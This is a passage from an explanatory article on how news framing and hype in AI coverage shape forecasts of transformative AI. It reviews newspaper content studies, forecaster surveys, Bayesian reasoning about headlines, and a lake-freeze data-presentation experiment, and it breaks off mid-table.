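# How news coverage of AI affects forecasts of transformative AI

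## News frames, forecasts and transformative AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect society, by some date. Governments, companies and people choosing a career plan around these forecasts. Many of these people learn about AI mainly from the news, which can present the same new model as a routine product update or as a turning point in history. Readers could be unprepared for a large change if they see only product updates, or prepare for one that is still far off if they see a turning point every month.

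These effects of coverage are hard to establish. Researchers would need evidence of what reporters wrote, what forecasters believed before and after the coverage, and how AI then developed, but they have mostly collected these separately. No known study traces a forecaster's mistake to the news that forecaster read.

### Frames and agendas

News organisations influence their readers partly by choosing which subjects to cover, which communication researchers call *agenda-setting*. A *frame* is a report's choice of what to stress about a subject and how to interpret it. Changing the frame changes what the same facts seem to mean. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the standard account, describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a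 remedy. For example, American news reports that used the "cold war" frame treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they said the first response would "save 200", 72% of people preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they described the same response by saying "400 people will die", 22% preferred it.

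Entman warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers. Readers bring their own categories, which can lead them to miss what a text stresses or focus on something it mentions only once. Counting frames in newspapers therefore doesn't show how they affect readers, which requires evidence from readers themselves.

Two frames matter most in coverage of AI. *Incremental framing* presents a development as another small step, or as less than its makers promised. *Breakthrough framing* presents it as revolutionary or as a break with the past. Breakthrough framing usually uses *hype rhetoric*, the language of revolution, superlatives and grand promises, which researchers can count. Either frame may be accurate in a given case.

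### What counts as transformative AI

The term *transformative AI* refers to AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a name for the developments it most cared about. Karnofsky's rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version offers three ways to qualify:

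- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

None of this requires a humanlike mind. A system that vastly sped up science and could do little else would count.

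The rough version concerns what happens to the world, while the jobs criterion concerns what AI *could* do, so a system might meet the criterion in a laboratory while the economy looked much as before. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who meet the definition take it to mean something far smaller, on the order of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to clear up the confusion by distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without spreading through the economy. Electricity spread nearly everywhere, yet by their reading it did not change the course of human welfare as the industrial revolution did. These changes were practically irreversible, meaning that no group could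 undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When the same economists set the topic for a 2025 conference, they described the AI's capabilities instead. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* uses a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase refers to millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

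The "Automated Coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is at the narrow end of the range. It is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It could arrive years before anything resembling an industrial revolution.

### Why the dates disagree

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

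Some timelines appear to disagree only because they forecast different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Factories that adopted electricity waited two to four decades for gains across their sector. AI may spread faster, since software needs no rewiring and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

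The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system can complete at a stated success rate. It measures capability alone. The research organisation METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much one panel's forecasts can differ between time horizons and AGI. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The same panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. AGI was defined strictly, as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Among superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments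 on mostly geopolitical questions, the corresponding dates were 2028 and 2047.

On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed that of agriculture by 2040, a decade before their median date for AGI. A reporter could truthfully put "2030", "2040" or "2050" in a headline about this survey.

Differences in target don't fully explain why forecasts differ. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. For both, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047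 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks began with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be possible.

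Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. Those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in forecasts could therefore result from a change in the question rather than from news coverage. Even when the question stays the same, the survey cannot separate the effects of new AI systems from the effects of articles about them.

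A *structural change* is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, as opposed to one unusual result. If an economy that has grown by 2% a year grows by 4%, forecasters can't tell from that figure alone whether it was a good year or the start of permanently faster growth. The industrial revolution was a structural change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called it a phase transition after which the old parameters no longer held.

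### From newsroom to forecast

News coverage changes forecasts through a series of steps. Editors choose a few events to cover, reporters draw on their sources to explain what the events mean, and readers revise their beliefs. Some of those readers are officials or investors who act on their revised beliefs. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a specialist may use the press only to find technical papers and learn nothing from an article's tone.

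Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, review research showing that the public understands AI poorly and relies instead on metaphors and cues from prominent people. Officials can also respond quickly to such cues. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a widely publicised statement, signed by leading researchers, on the risk of human extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the experts' warnings when he proposed steps toward global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres presented the field as united when it was divided. The episode is weaker evidence of the press's influence, because Guterres could have read the statement without seeing an article about it.

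Companies and public bodies also influence the news. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, point out that journalists depend on them for leads and information, so public relations can shape the agenda and the frame. An official and a newspaper may therefore agree because the official was the newspaper's source.

### Promises that attract money

Investors and officials who act on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The sociology of expectations studies the effects of promises about a technology before anyone can tell whether they are true. According to Vicsek and colleagues' summary, a shared vision of the future aligns researchers, firms and governments, steers research agendas, makes spending look legitimate and attracts investment. Disappointment can drive that investment away again. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*,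 describe a small example at the Associated Press, where staff found it easier to justify an initiative and win resources for it after presenting it as an "AI project".

This makes forecasts harder to judge. An article that exaggerates how close a capability is may help raise the money that brings it closer. If the capability then arrives on time, the forecast was right, but the evidence may not have supported it when it was made. The theory describes a mechanism but does not quantify it, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the spending on AI depends on promises and how much on products that already work.

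Vicsek and colleagues classify coverage as hype only if it uses hype rhetoric and media attention to the subject is rising. The rise is relative, so a subject with 50 articles a year can qualify if it had far fewer before, and the result can depend on which earlier period is used for comparison. They reserve "massive-scale hype" for cases where the total volume is also large. In everyday use "hype" means exaggeration, but their definition doesn't depend on whether the promises are true, so accurate coverage of a real revolution could qualify.

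The best-known model of hype is the Hype Cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. An initial trigger leads up to a "peak of inflated expectations", down into a "trough of disillusionment", and then along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Critics call the model a folk theory. Studies of actual technologies have found repeated cycles, small local hypes, and hopeful and disappointed stories circulating at the same time. Rhetoric and attention may rise at different times, and some technologies never reach the plateau. A forecaster who treats the curve as a law will take any period of enthusiasm as proof that a slump is coming.

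### What a headline is worth

A report of a breakthrough should change a reader's mind less if such reports often appear when there has been no breakthrough. A small calculation with invented numbers makes this exact.

Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. A real breakthrough occurs in 60% of months if progress is fast and in 30% if it is slow. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a real breakthrough it is 0.60/0.30, or 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so even odds become 2 to 1. If a newspaper reports every real breakthrough and no false ones, a breakthrough headline should raise the reader's probability of fast progress from 50% to 67%.

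The newspaper might also announce a breakthrough in half of the months that had none. The headline would then appear with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80 if progress is fast and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is slow. The ratio would fall to 0.80/0.65, about 1.23, and the reader should raise the probability of fast progress only to 55%. A headline that ran every month would give no evidence about the speed of progress.

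| The newspaper's habit | Chance of headline, fast progress | Chance of headline, slow progress | Belief in fast progress after a headline | Belief after a month without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces real breakthroughs only | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Also announces one in half of other months | 80% | 65% | 55% | 36% |
| Announces one every month | 100% | 100% | 50% | (never happens) |
| Reports half of real breakthroughs as routine | 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
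| Reports all of them as routine | 0% | 0% | (never happens) | 50% |

False alarms make a headline announcing a breakthrough weaker evidence that one occurred, but a month without such headlines still means that there was no breakthrough. If the press instead reports real breakthroughs as routine, the rare headline remains as reliable as before, but a quiet month becomes weaker evidence that no breakthrough occurred, because one may have been reported as routine.

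All of these figures are for a reader who knows the newspaper's habits. A reader who wrongly trusts it to be accurate does much worse. After six monthly headlines from a newspaper that always announces a breakthrough, the trusting reader has doubled the odds six times, to 64 to 1, and is 98% sure that progress is fast. After six quiet months from a newspaper that reports everything as routine, the same reader is about 97% sure that progress is slow. Neither newspaper has supplied any evidence, so coverage can make trusting readers confident and wrong, as well as leaving informed readers with less evidence. Measuring newspaper content cannot show which kind of reader a forecaster is.

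### When only unusual events make the news

Even a newspaper that never exaggerates has to choose which events to report. In *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (2013), the economist Kristoffer Nimark starts from the newsroom maxim that "dog bites man" is not news and "man bites dog" is. He asks what rational people should infer when more unusual events are more likely to be reported. His example is Movers, a Bloomberg Television segment that covers the few stocks whose prices changed most that day. A viewer who hears only that a stock is on the programme can infer that its price has probably moved a lot.

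The formal version compares two possible outcomes, an unusual one x′ and a common one x″. Let S = 1 mean that a report appears. If a report is likelier after x′ than after x″, Bayes' rule gives

p(x′ | S = 1) / p(x″ | S = 1) > p(x′) / p(x″).

The existence of the report therefore makes the unusual outcome more probable relative to the common one, whatever the report contains. If no report appears, the common outcome becomes relatively more probable, because common outcomes are more likely to go unreported.

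Rational readers therefore react more strongly to such a report than to an equally precise one that would have appeared anyway. They can also end up *less* certain than if they had seen no report, because the fact that the report appeared can widen the range of possibilities more than its content narrows it. In Nimark's model, this happens when the variance of the error in the report exceeds σ²/(1 − 1/γ), where σ² is the variance of outcomes when there is no report and γ is the factor by which that variance grows when there is one.

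If σ² = 1, γ = 4 and readers have private information with an error variance of 1, the variance of their final estimate is 0.50 without a report. A report with an error variance of 0.5 lowers this to 0.31, while a vaguer one, with an error variance of 2, raises it to 0.57. A report that raises the variance also makes readers disagree more with one another, because each relies more on private information. Selective news still helps on average, even though a particular report can leave everyone more uncertain.

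Nimark fitted the model to American data that included individual answers from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The fitted model implied that a productivity change of a given size affected output more than eight times as strongly in some episodes as at other times. But the data fitted a rival model better, in which volatility changes for reasons outside the model and the public report about productivity appears every quarter. Nimark takes the finding that public reports matter more in volatile periods as qualified support for selective news, but concedes that the real cause may have nothing to do with news.

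The same logic applies beyond productivity, and for AI it suggests that the news could miss a lasting rise in the pace of progress. Such a rise could consist of many months that each look too ordinary to make the news, so a reader who relied on the news alone would conclude every month that nothing unusual had happened. Nimark distinguishes news from statistics, which agencies usually publish on schedule whatever the results. Regular measurements of AI progress could reveal the change if someone compared them over a long enough period.

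## What leading newspapers printed in the year before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) familiar to the public, on 30 November 2022. If newspapers had presented AI as advancing in small steps, their readers may have been poorly prepared for it. Vicsek and colleagues examined this coverage most closely, studying articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, so their sample ends five months before the release.

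They found little hype, although critics often accuse journalists of hyping AI and several other studies appear to agree. The findings differ mostly because the researchers read different articles, written at different times, and meant different things by "hype".

### How the researchers coded the articles

Vicsek and colleagues searched a news database for articles with AI as a main subject and kept those that discussed it in the title or first paragraph. This left 208 articles: 100 from the *Journal*, 60 from the *Times* and 48 from the *Post*. Three graduate students practised on examples and then coded the articles on 40 variables, including the people cited, the benefits and drawbacks mentioned, and whether they focused on the past, present or future. The coders' agreement on a subset generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected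 by chance.

Comparisons of AI with electricity or fire, for example, counted as hype rhetoric. The students recorded *disappointment rhetoric* when an article described AI as falling short of earlier expectations. One article could contain both. Predictions of catastrophe did not count as hype, no matter how powerful the predicted AI was.

The trend in media attention, which also matters for their definition of hype, was ambiguous. The three newspapers published little about AI before 2016. Their coverage peaked in 2019 and then declined, so the year under study was quiet compared with 2019 but busy compared with the early 2010s. Because hype rhetoric was rare, Vicsek and colleagues concluded that this was a period of "disillusionment" rather than hype, a phase in which expectations are still more positive than negative but no longer extravagant.

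### More disappointment than hype

Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was considerably more common than hype, and more prominent. It sometimes appeared in the headline or throughout the article, while hype was usually limited to one or two sentences connected with someone from the industry who was developing the product. In July 2021 the *Times* looked back on Watson, IBM's heavily promoted AI system, as a warning about hype and hubris. On 29 June 2022, the day before the sample ends, the *Journal* reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations". Some journalists described progress as evolution rather than revolution, and some welcomed the slow pace because it preserved jobs.

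About 90% of the articles focused on the present, and only five were entirely about the future. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Only five articles mentioned fears of massive job losses.

The most common criticism, made in 53% of articles, was that AI had shortcomings, but 57% of articles described AI as fast, capable or working well. Some articles did both, praising one product and criticising another.

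Overall, 46% of articles were mainly positive, meaning that benefits outweighed drawbacks, and 37% were mainly negative. Most of this difference comes from the *Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample. Of its articles, 58% were mainly positive and 27% mainly negative. The figures were 38% and 43% for the *Times*, and 29% and 50% for the *Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, 42% of articles would be mainly positive and 40% mainly negative.

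### The people reporters cited

An article's tone was closely related to its sources. Vicsek and colleagues counted people as invested if they had a stake in the AI product under discussion. These people included university researchers describing their own systems, who may be hoping for funding.

| People cited | Articles | Mainly positive | Mainly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
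| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody invested in the product | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that cited only people with a stake were also almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that cited only people without one.

Reporters' choice of sources may have influenced the tone, but an article's subject could also explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a new product will call the company that made it, while one covering a harmful use of AI is more likely to call a politician or an activist. Costs dominated in 63% of the articles that cited government sources and in seven of the eight that cited activists. The group without invested sources is also small (its 12% is only five articles) and includes articles that cited nobody. A better test would compare reports of the same announcement that cited different people.

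Of the 52 articles that cited only invested people, 11 were still mainly negative because the journalists added their own criticism. They did so in 38% of such articles in the *Times* and 7% in the *Journal*.

### What the timing can show

Vicsek and colleagues argue that even articles about the present can shape expectations of the future. Readers who learn about a system's limitations, but not how developers might overcome them, may assume that little will change. Anyone who assumed this in June 2022 was soon surprised. The study therefore somewhat supports the worry about incremental framing, since these newspapers stressed limits and modest improvements shortly before AI spread to a mass public.

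The journalists may still have been right about what they reported. An accurate article about one system's errors remains accurate when a better system arrives, but readers can forecast from it only by assuming how quickly such errors will disappear. For example, the *Times* could be right that Watson had failed to live up to IBM's promises, but Watson worked very differently from the large language models behind ChatGPT, so its failure was weak evidence about them.

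Some of the disappointment had little to do with the speed of progress. Vicsek and colleagues give the example of a June 2022 *Post* essay in which the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged engineers to stop claiming to be building "über-intelligence" and journalists to hold powerful companies to account. Someone could agree with both recommendations and still expect rapid progress.

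About 41% of the articles in the sample compared AI's present with its future, and the vast majority of these expected improvement in at least some respects. Vicsek and colleagues report only whether articles expected the future to be better or worse, so their results cannot show whether journalists expected too little progress by a given date.

Journalists may also have been passing on what experts believed. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected high-level machine intelligence much later than those surveyed in 2023, so a reporter who summarised their views faithfully would have sounded cautious. But in May 2022, during the sample year, the community forecast for general AI on the website Metaculus moved sharply earlier, which suggests that its members were not following the tone of these newspapers.

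Vicsek and colleagues chose this year because generative AI took off afterwards, so hindsight also affects the comparison. Researchers would need to code many more years of coverage in the same way to learn whether disappointment in the press usually comes before a breakthrough. Earlier disappointment with AI was followed by "AI winters", long periods of reduced investment.

The number of articles may be better evidence of a blind spot than their tone. In Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), Vicsek says that generative AI was technologically mature well before 2022 but received relatively little press attention. "Mature" may overstate it, since ChatGPT's free, simple chat interface was new. But OpenAI had given developers access to GPT-3, an earlier large language model, in 2020, and the three newspapers published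 fewer articles about AI in 2021–22 than in 2019. This would be a failure of agenda-setting, which framing the existing articles differently would not have corrected.

### Evidence of an industry-led press

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products included smartphones, running shoes and brain preservation. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented AI as able to solve problems as different as cancer and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best solution.

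Most of these stories were about a single product, but many incremental stories may together suggest a breakthrough. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, the same research team argued that British coverage as a whole created the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. One report about an AI running shoe promises little, but a reader who sees AI in shoes, hospitals and power stations may conclude that it can do anything. The team based its argument on a close reading of the articles, so the effect on readers remains a hypothesis.

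Coverage that relies on academic sources is not necessarily independent of industry. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted news mentions of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in each of two countries, the UK and the US. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the specialists received none. There was no statistically significant relationship between a specialist's academic citations and news mentions.

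Company publicity could explain this pattern, or companies may hire academics who are already famous. Journalists also told Brennen and colleagues that they return to people who give quick, usable quotations, and some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles. One appearance can therefore lead to several more, and newspapers that seem to agree may be quoting the same interview.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles that mentioned AI, published in five US newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic in 35% of the articles, and 65% cited someone from a company, while 29% cited a scientist. But coverage of benefits and risks was fairly even, with 24% of articles discussing only benefits, 22% only risks, 25% both and 29% neither. Journalists also described five of the risks, including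 misuse and job losses, more specifically than any benefit.

Chuan and colleagues also found that 61% of articles used *episodic* framing, which presents a subject through a particular event or example, while 27% used *thematic* framing, which places it in a broader context. The prevalence of episodic framing may matter more for forecasts than the balance of benefits and risks, because readers who see one product launch after another get little help judging whether the launches form a trend.

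Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, draws on this research to argue that journalists often take industry claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and had an economic focus, and Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media. He reports that many computer scientists complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and focuses too much on "killer robots". Such articles exist, but in his reading of the research they do not dominate.

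### Drama and caution

Coverage of AI had begun to turn more critical before ChatGPT, according to *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022). The study used software to analyse 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The tone was slightly more negative in the two newspapers than in the two technology publications. The total number of articles peaked in 2018, and the number about AI governance rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

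*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examines AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. It rejects the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI. Instead, it describes the coverage as a "technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists become actors themselves. All three newspapers published comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain.

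Magalhães still criticises the journalists, arguing that they served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. Such coverage would be hard to classify as incremental. It could lead readers to expect a large change without indicating when it would come or what it would be.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American group contained Canada's *Globe and Mail* and the three newspapers in Vicsek and colleagues' study. Two AI models read 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 and reduced the "moral" of each to a few keywords. North American articles stood out for keywords such as *skepticism*, *risk* and *greed*, and had keywords such as *progress* and *cooperation* less often than articles elsewhere.

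This caution may have been a habit of North American journalism more than a reaction to AI. The models rated 33% of North American AI articles as negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But they also gave that rating to 41% of a comparison group of North American articles that matched the search terms without being mainly about AI. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere, but adjusting for each article's general negativity reduced the gap to 5 points.

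That reduction needs careful interpretation for two reasons. A cautionary message can itself make an article negative, so the adjustment may remove part of the difference it is meant to explain. The published instructions also told the models to judge how an article portrayed *AI*, so it is unclear what their ratings of articles on other subjects mean. Piper and Pearman do not claim to have shown that general negativity causes the caution.

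### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | Business topics and company sources lead; benefits and risks nearly even |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | Most articles concern industry products and initiatives |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, four US and UK outlets | 2010–2021 | Coverage grows more critical |
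| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | 2021–2022 | Disappointment outweighs hype |
| University of Manchester | Three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | 2020–2023 | AI appears inevitable but uncertain |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles, 12 outlets in four regions | 2022–2024 | North American coverage is unusually cautious |

Some of these findings are compatible, because "industry-led" refers to where stories come from, not to whether their language is hype. Companies can supply most of the stories and sources without persuading journalists to predict a revolution. In Vicsek and colleagues' own sample, 167 of the 208 articles (80%) cited at least one person with a stake in the product.

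Researchers also selected their articles differently. Chuan and colleagues accepted any article that mentioned AI, while Vicsek and colleagues required AI to be central. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of AI risks in the news of six countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos identified 178,172 articles but could download only 17.5% of them, partly because of paywalls. The downloaded articles may reflect what people read for free better than what subscribers to leading newspapers read. Allaham and colleagues also set out to find negative effects of AI, so their results cannot show whether coverage was negative overall.

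The period matters because both AI and the coverage of it changed. A sample ending in 2018 covers years of growing press interest, while one from 2021–22 covers a lull. After ChatGPT, journalists had a widely used product to write about. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed its effects on society and the economy. Vicsek and colleagues' finding therefore cannot be extended to later coverage, even in the same newspapers.

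Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of hype. Lewis and colleagues describe it as a wave of rising expectations, which could spread among investors and companies while newspapers remain sceptical. Vicsek and colleagues looked for grandiose optimism in the text of articles. They acknowledge that other researchers also recognise "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's capabilities with predictions of catastrophe. They add that such coverage seems to have grown since ChatGPT. Including it would have changed their results little, because warnings of human extinction were rare in their sample, but it could greatly change the results for a later sample.

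For forecasts of transformative AI, the size of the expected change matters more than whether journalists welcome it. Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary keywords includes *risk*, *safety* and *trust*. These words could apply equally to an article about an unreliable chatbot and to one about a machine that might escape human control. Both articles would count as cautionary, although the first suggests that AI is weaker than people think and the second that it may soon be far stronger.

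## The lake-freeze experiment: one trend shown two ways

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested how presentation affects readers by showing two groups the same kind of change in a warming town in different formats. One group saw the town's winter temperatures, and the other saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The group that saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more.

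The idea for the experiment came from interviews Grace Liu conducted as an undergraduate with residents of Princeton, New Jersey. Winters there have warmed by about 4°F since 1970, according to the climate news outlet Grist. Residents knew they could skate on Lake Carnegie less often, but did not necessarily connect this with climate change.

### Temperatures or ice

The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after removing those who failed an attention check or looked at the graph for less than two seconds. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and ice skating on the lake, and then saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. The graph came from one of 18 pairs, each with a graph of temperatures and a graph of lake freezes, matched for how strongly they correlated with time. The correlations ranged from 0.1, a trend that is hard to see, to 0.7, a clear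 one. The underlying change was always gradual.

Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town, how much its temperature had changed in 50 years, and how much the frequency of freezing had changed. In a later experiment, 235 other people answered similar questions about real lakes.

| Average rating | Fictional town, temperature graph | Fictional town, lake graph | Real lakes, temperature graph | Real lakes, lake graph |
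|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in freezing | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

People who saw the lake record even perceived more change in *temperature* than people who saw the temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a main effect on perceived impact of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which means the group averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, but it appeared at every strength of trend.

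The gap appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 440 people. In another version, with 301 people, they drew a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming obvious. The lake group still gave higher ratings, so failure to notice the warming is not the only cause of the gap.

However, matching the correlations may not have made the two trends equal. Turning temperatures into a yes-or-no record discards information, which usually weakens the correlation with time. If the temperatures are roughly normally distributed and the threshold is in the middle, the correlation falls by about a fifth. A freeze record with a correlation of 0.4 would then imply a correlation of about 0.5 in the underlying temperatures, so participants who inferred more warming from the lake record could have been partly right.

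The experiment with real lakes avoids this problem, because each pair of graphs came from the same place. But the researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which could favour the lake graphs over the temperature graphs.

The lake data may also have made people sad about lost skating. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data labeled either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The emotional associations of the freeze labels explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear, but both sets of labels produced similar ratings when it was clear.

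None of these experiments can show which group was more accurate, because there is no correct answer to how affected a fictional town is on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Seeing a break that is not there

Liu and colleagues propose that yes-or-no data creates the illusion of a sudden shift. When a lake froze in most of the early winters on record but few of the later ones, viewers divide the record into a period when it froze and a period when it did not, and judge the change by the contrast between them. Temperatures vary from year to year, so viewers of temperature data can attribute a slow rise to ordinary variation.

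In a test with 392 people, 73% of those who saw a lake-freeze graph reported a *changepoint*, a point where the pattern shifts, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The lake-freeze group also agreed more closely on when the changepoint happened. The average impact rating was 7.65 among people who reported a changepoint and 6.7 among everyone else.

This supports only part of the explanation. The instructions defined a changepoint as a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern, so some people may have reported one because of a single unusual winter. In this experiment, the lake group's average rating was about 0.77 points higher than the temperature group's, and the extra changepoints account for little of that gap. If the lake group had reported changepoints only as often as the temperature group, with the average ratings of those who did and did not report one unchanged,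 the gap would still have been about 0.60. The lake graphs may have made the perceived shifts seem larger as well as more common, but the published averages are not enough to separate this from other causes.

### A model of the illusion

The researchers also built a computational model that looks for the most likely position of a break. If X is the record and δ is the break's position, Bayes' rule gives

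P(δ = i | X) ∝ P(X | δ = i) × P(δ = i).

The last term is the same for every year, because the model initially treats all years as equally likely for the break. The other term on the right is the probability of the record if the break came after year i. For the lake, the model assumes one probability of freezing before the break and another after it. For temperatures, it assumes one average before the break and another after it, with the same variance around both.

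Ten invented winters show how the formats differ. The temperature rises by exactly 0.4°F each winter, and the lake freezes in any winter colder than 29°F. The last two columns show where the model would place a break. The calculation assumes that all freezing probabilities and all average temperatures are equally likely beforehand, and it uses the variance of the ten temperatures.

| Winter | Temperature | Lake | Probability of a break after this winter, from temperatures | The same, from the lake record |
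|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2°F | Froze | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 27.6°F | Froze | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 28.0°F | Froze | 12% | 4% |
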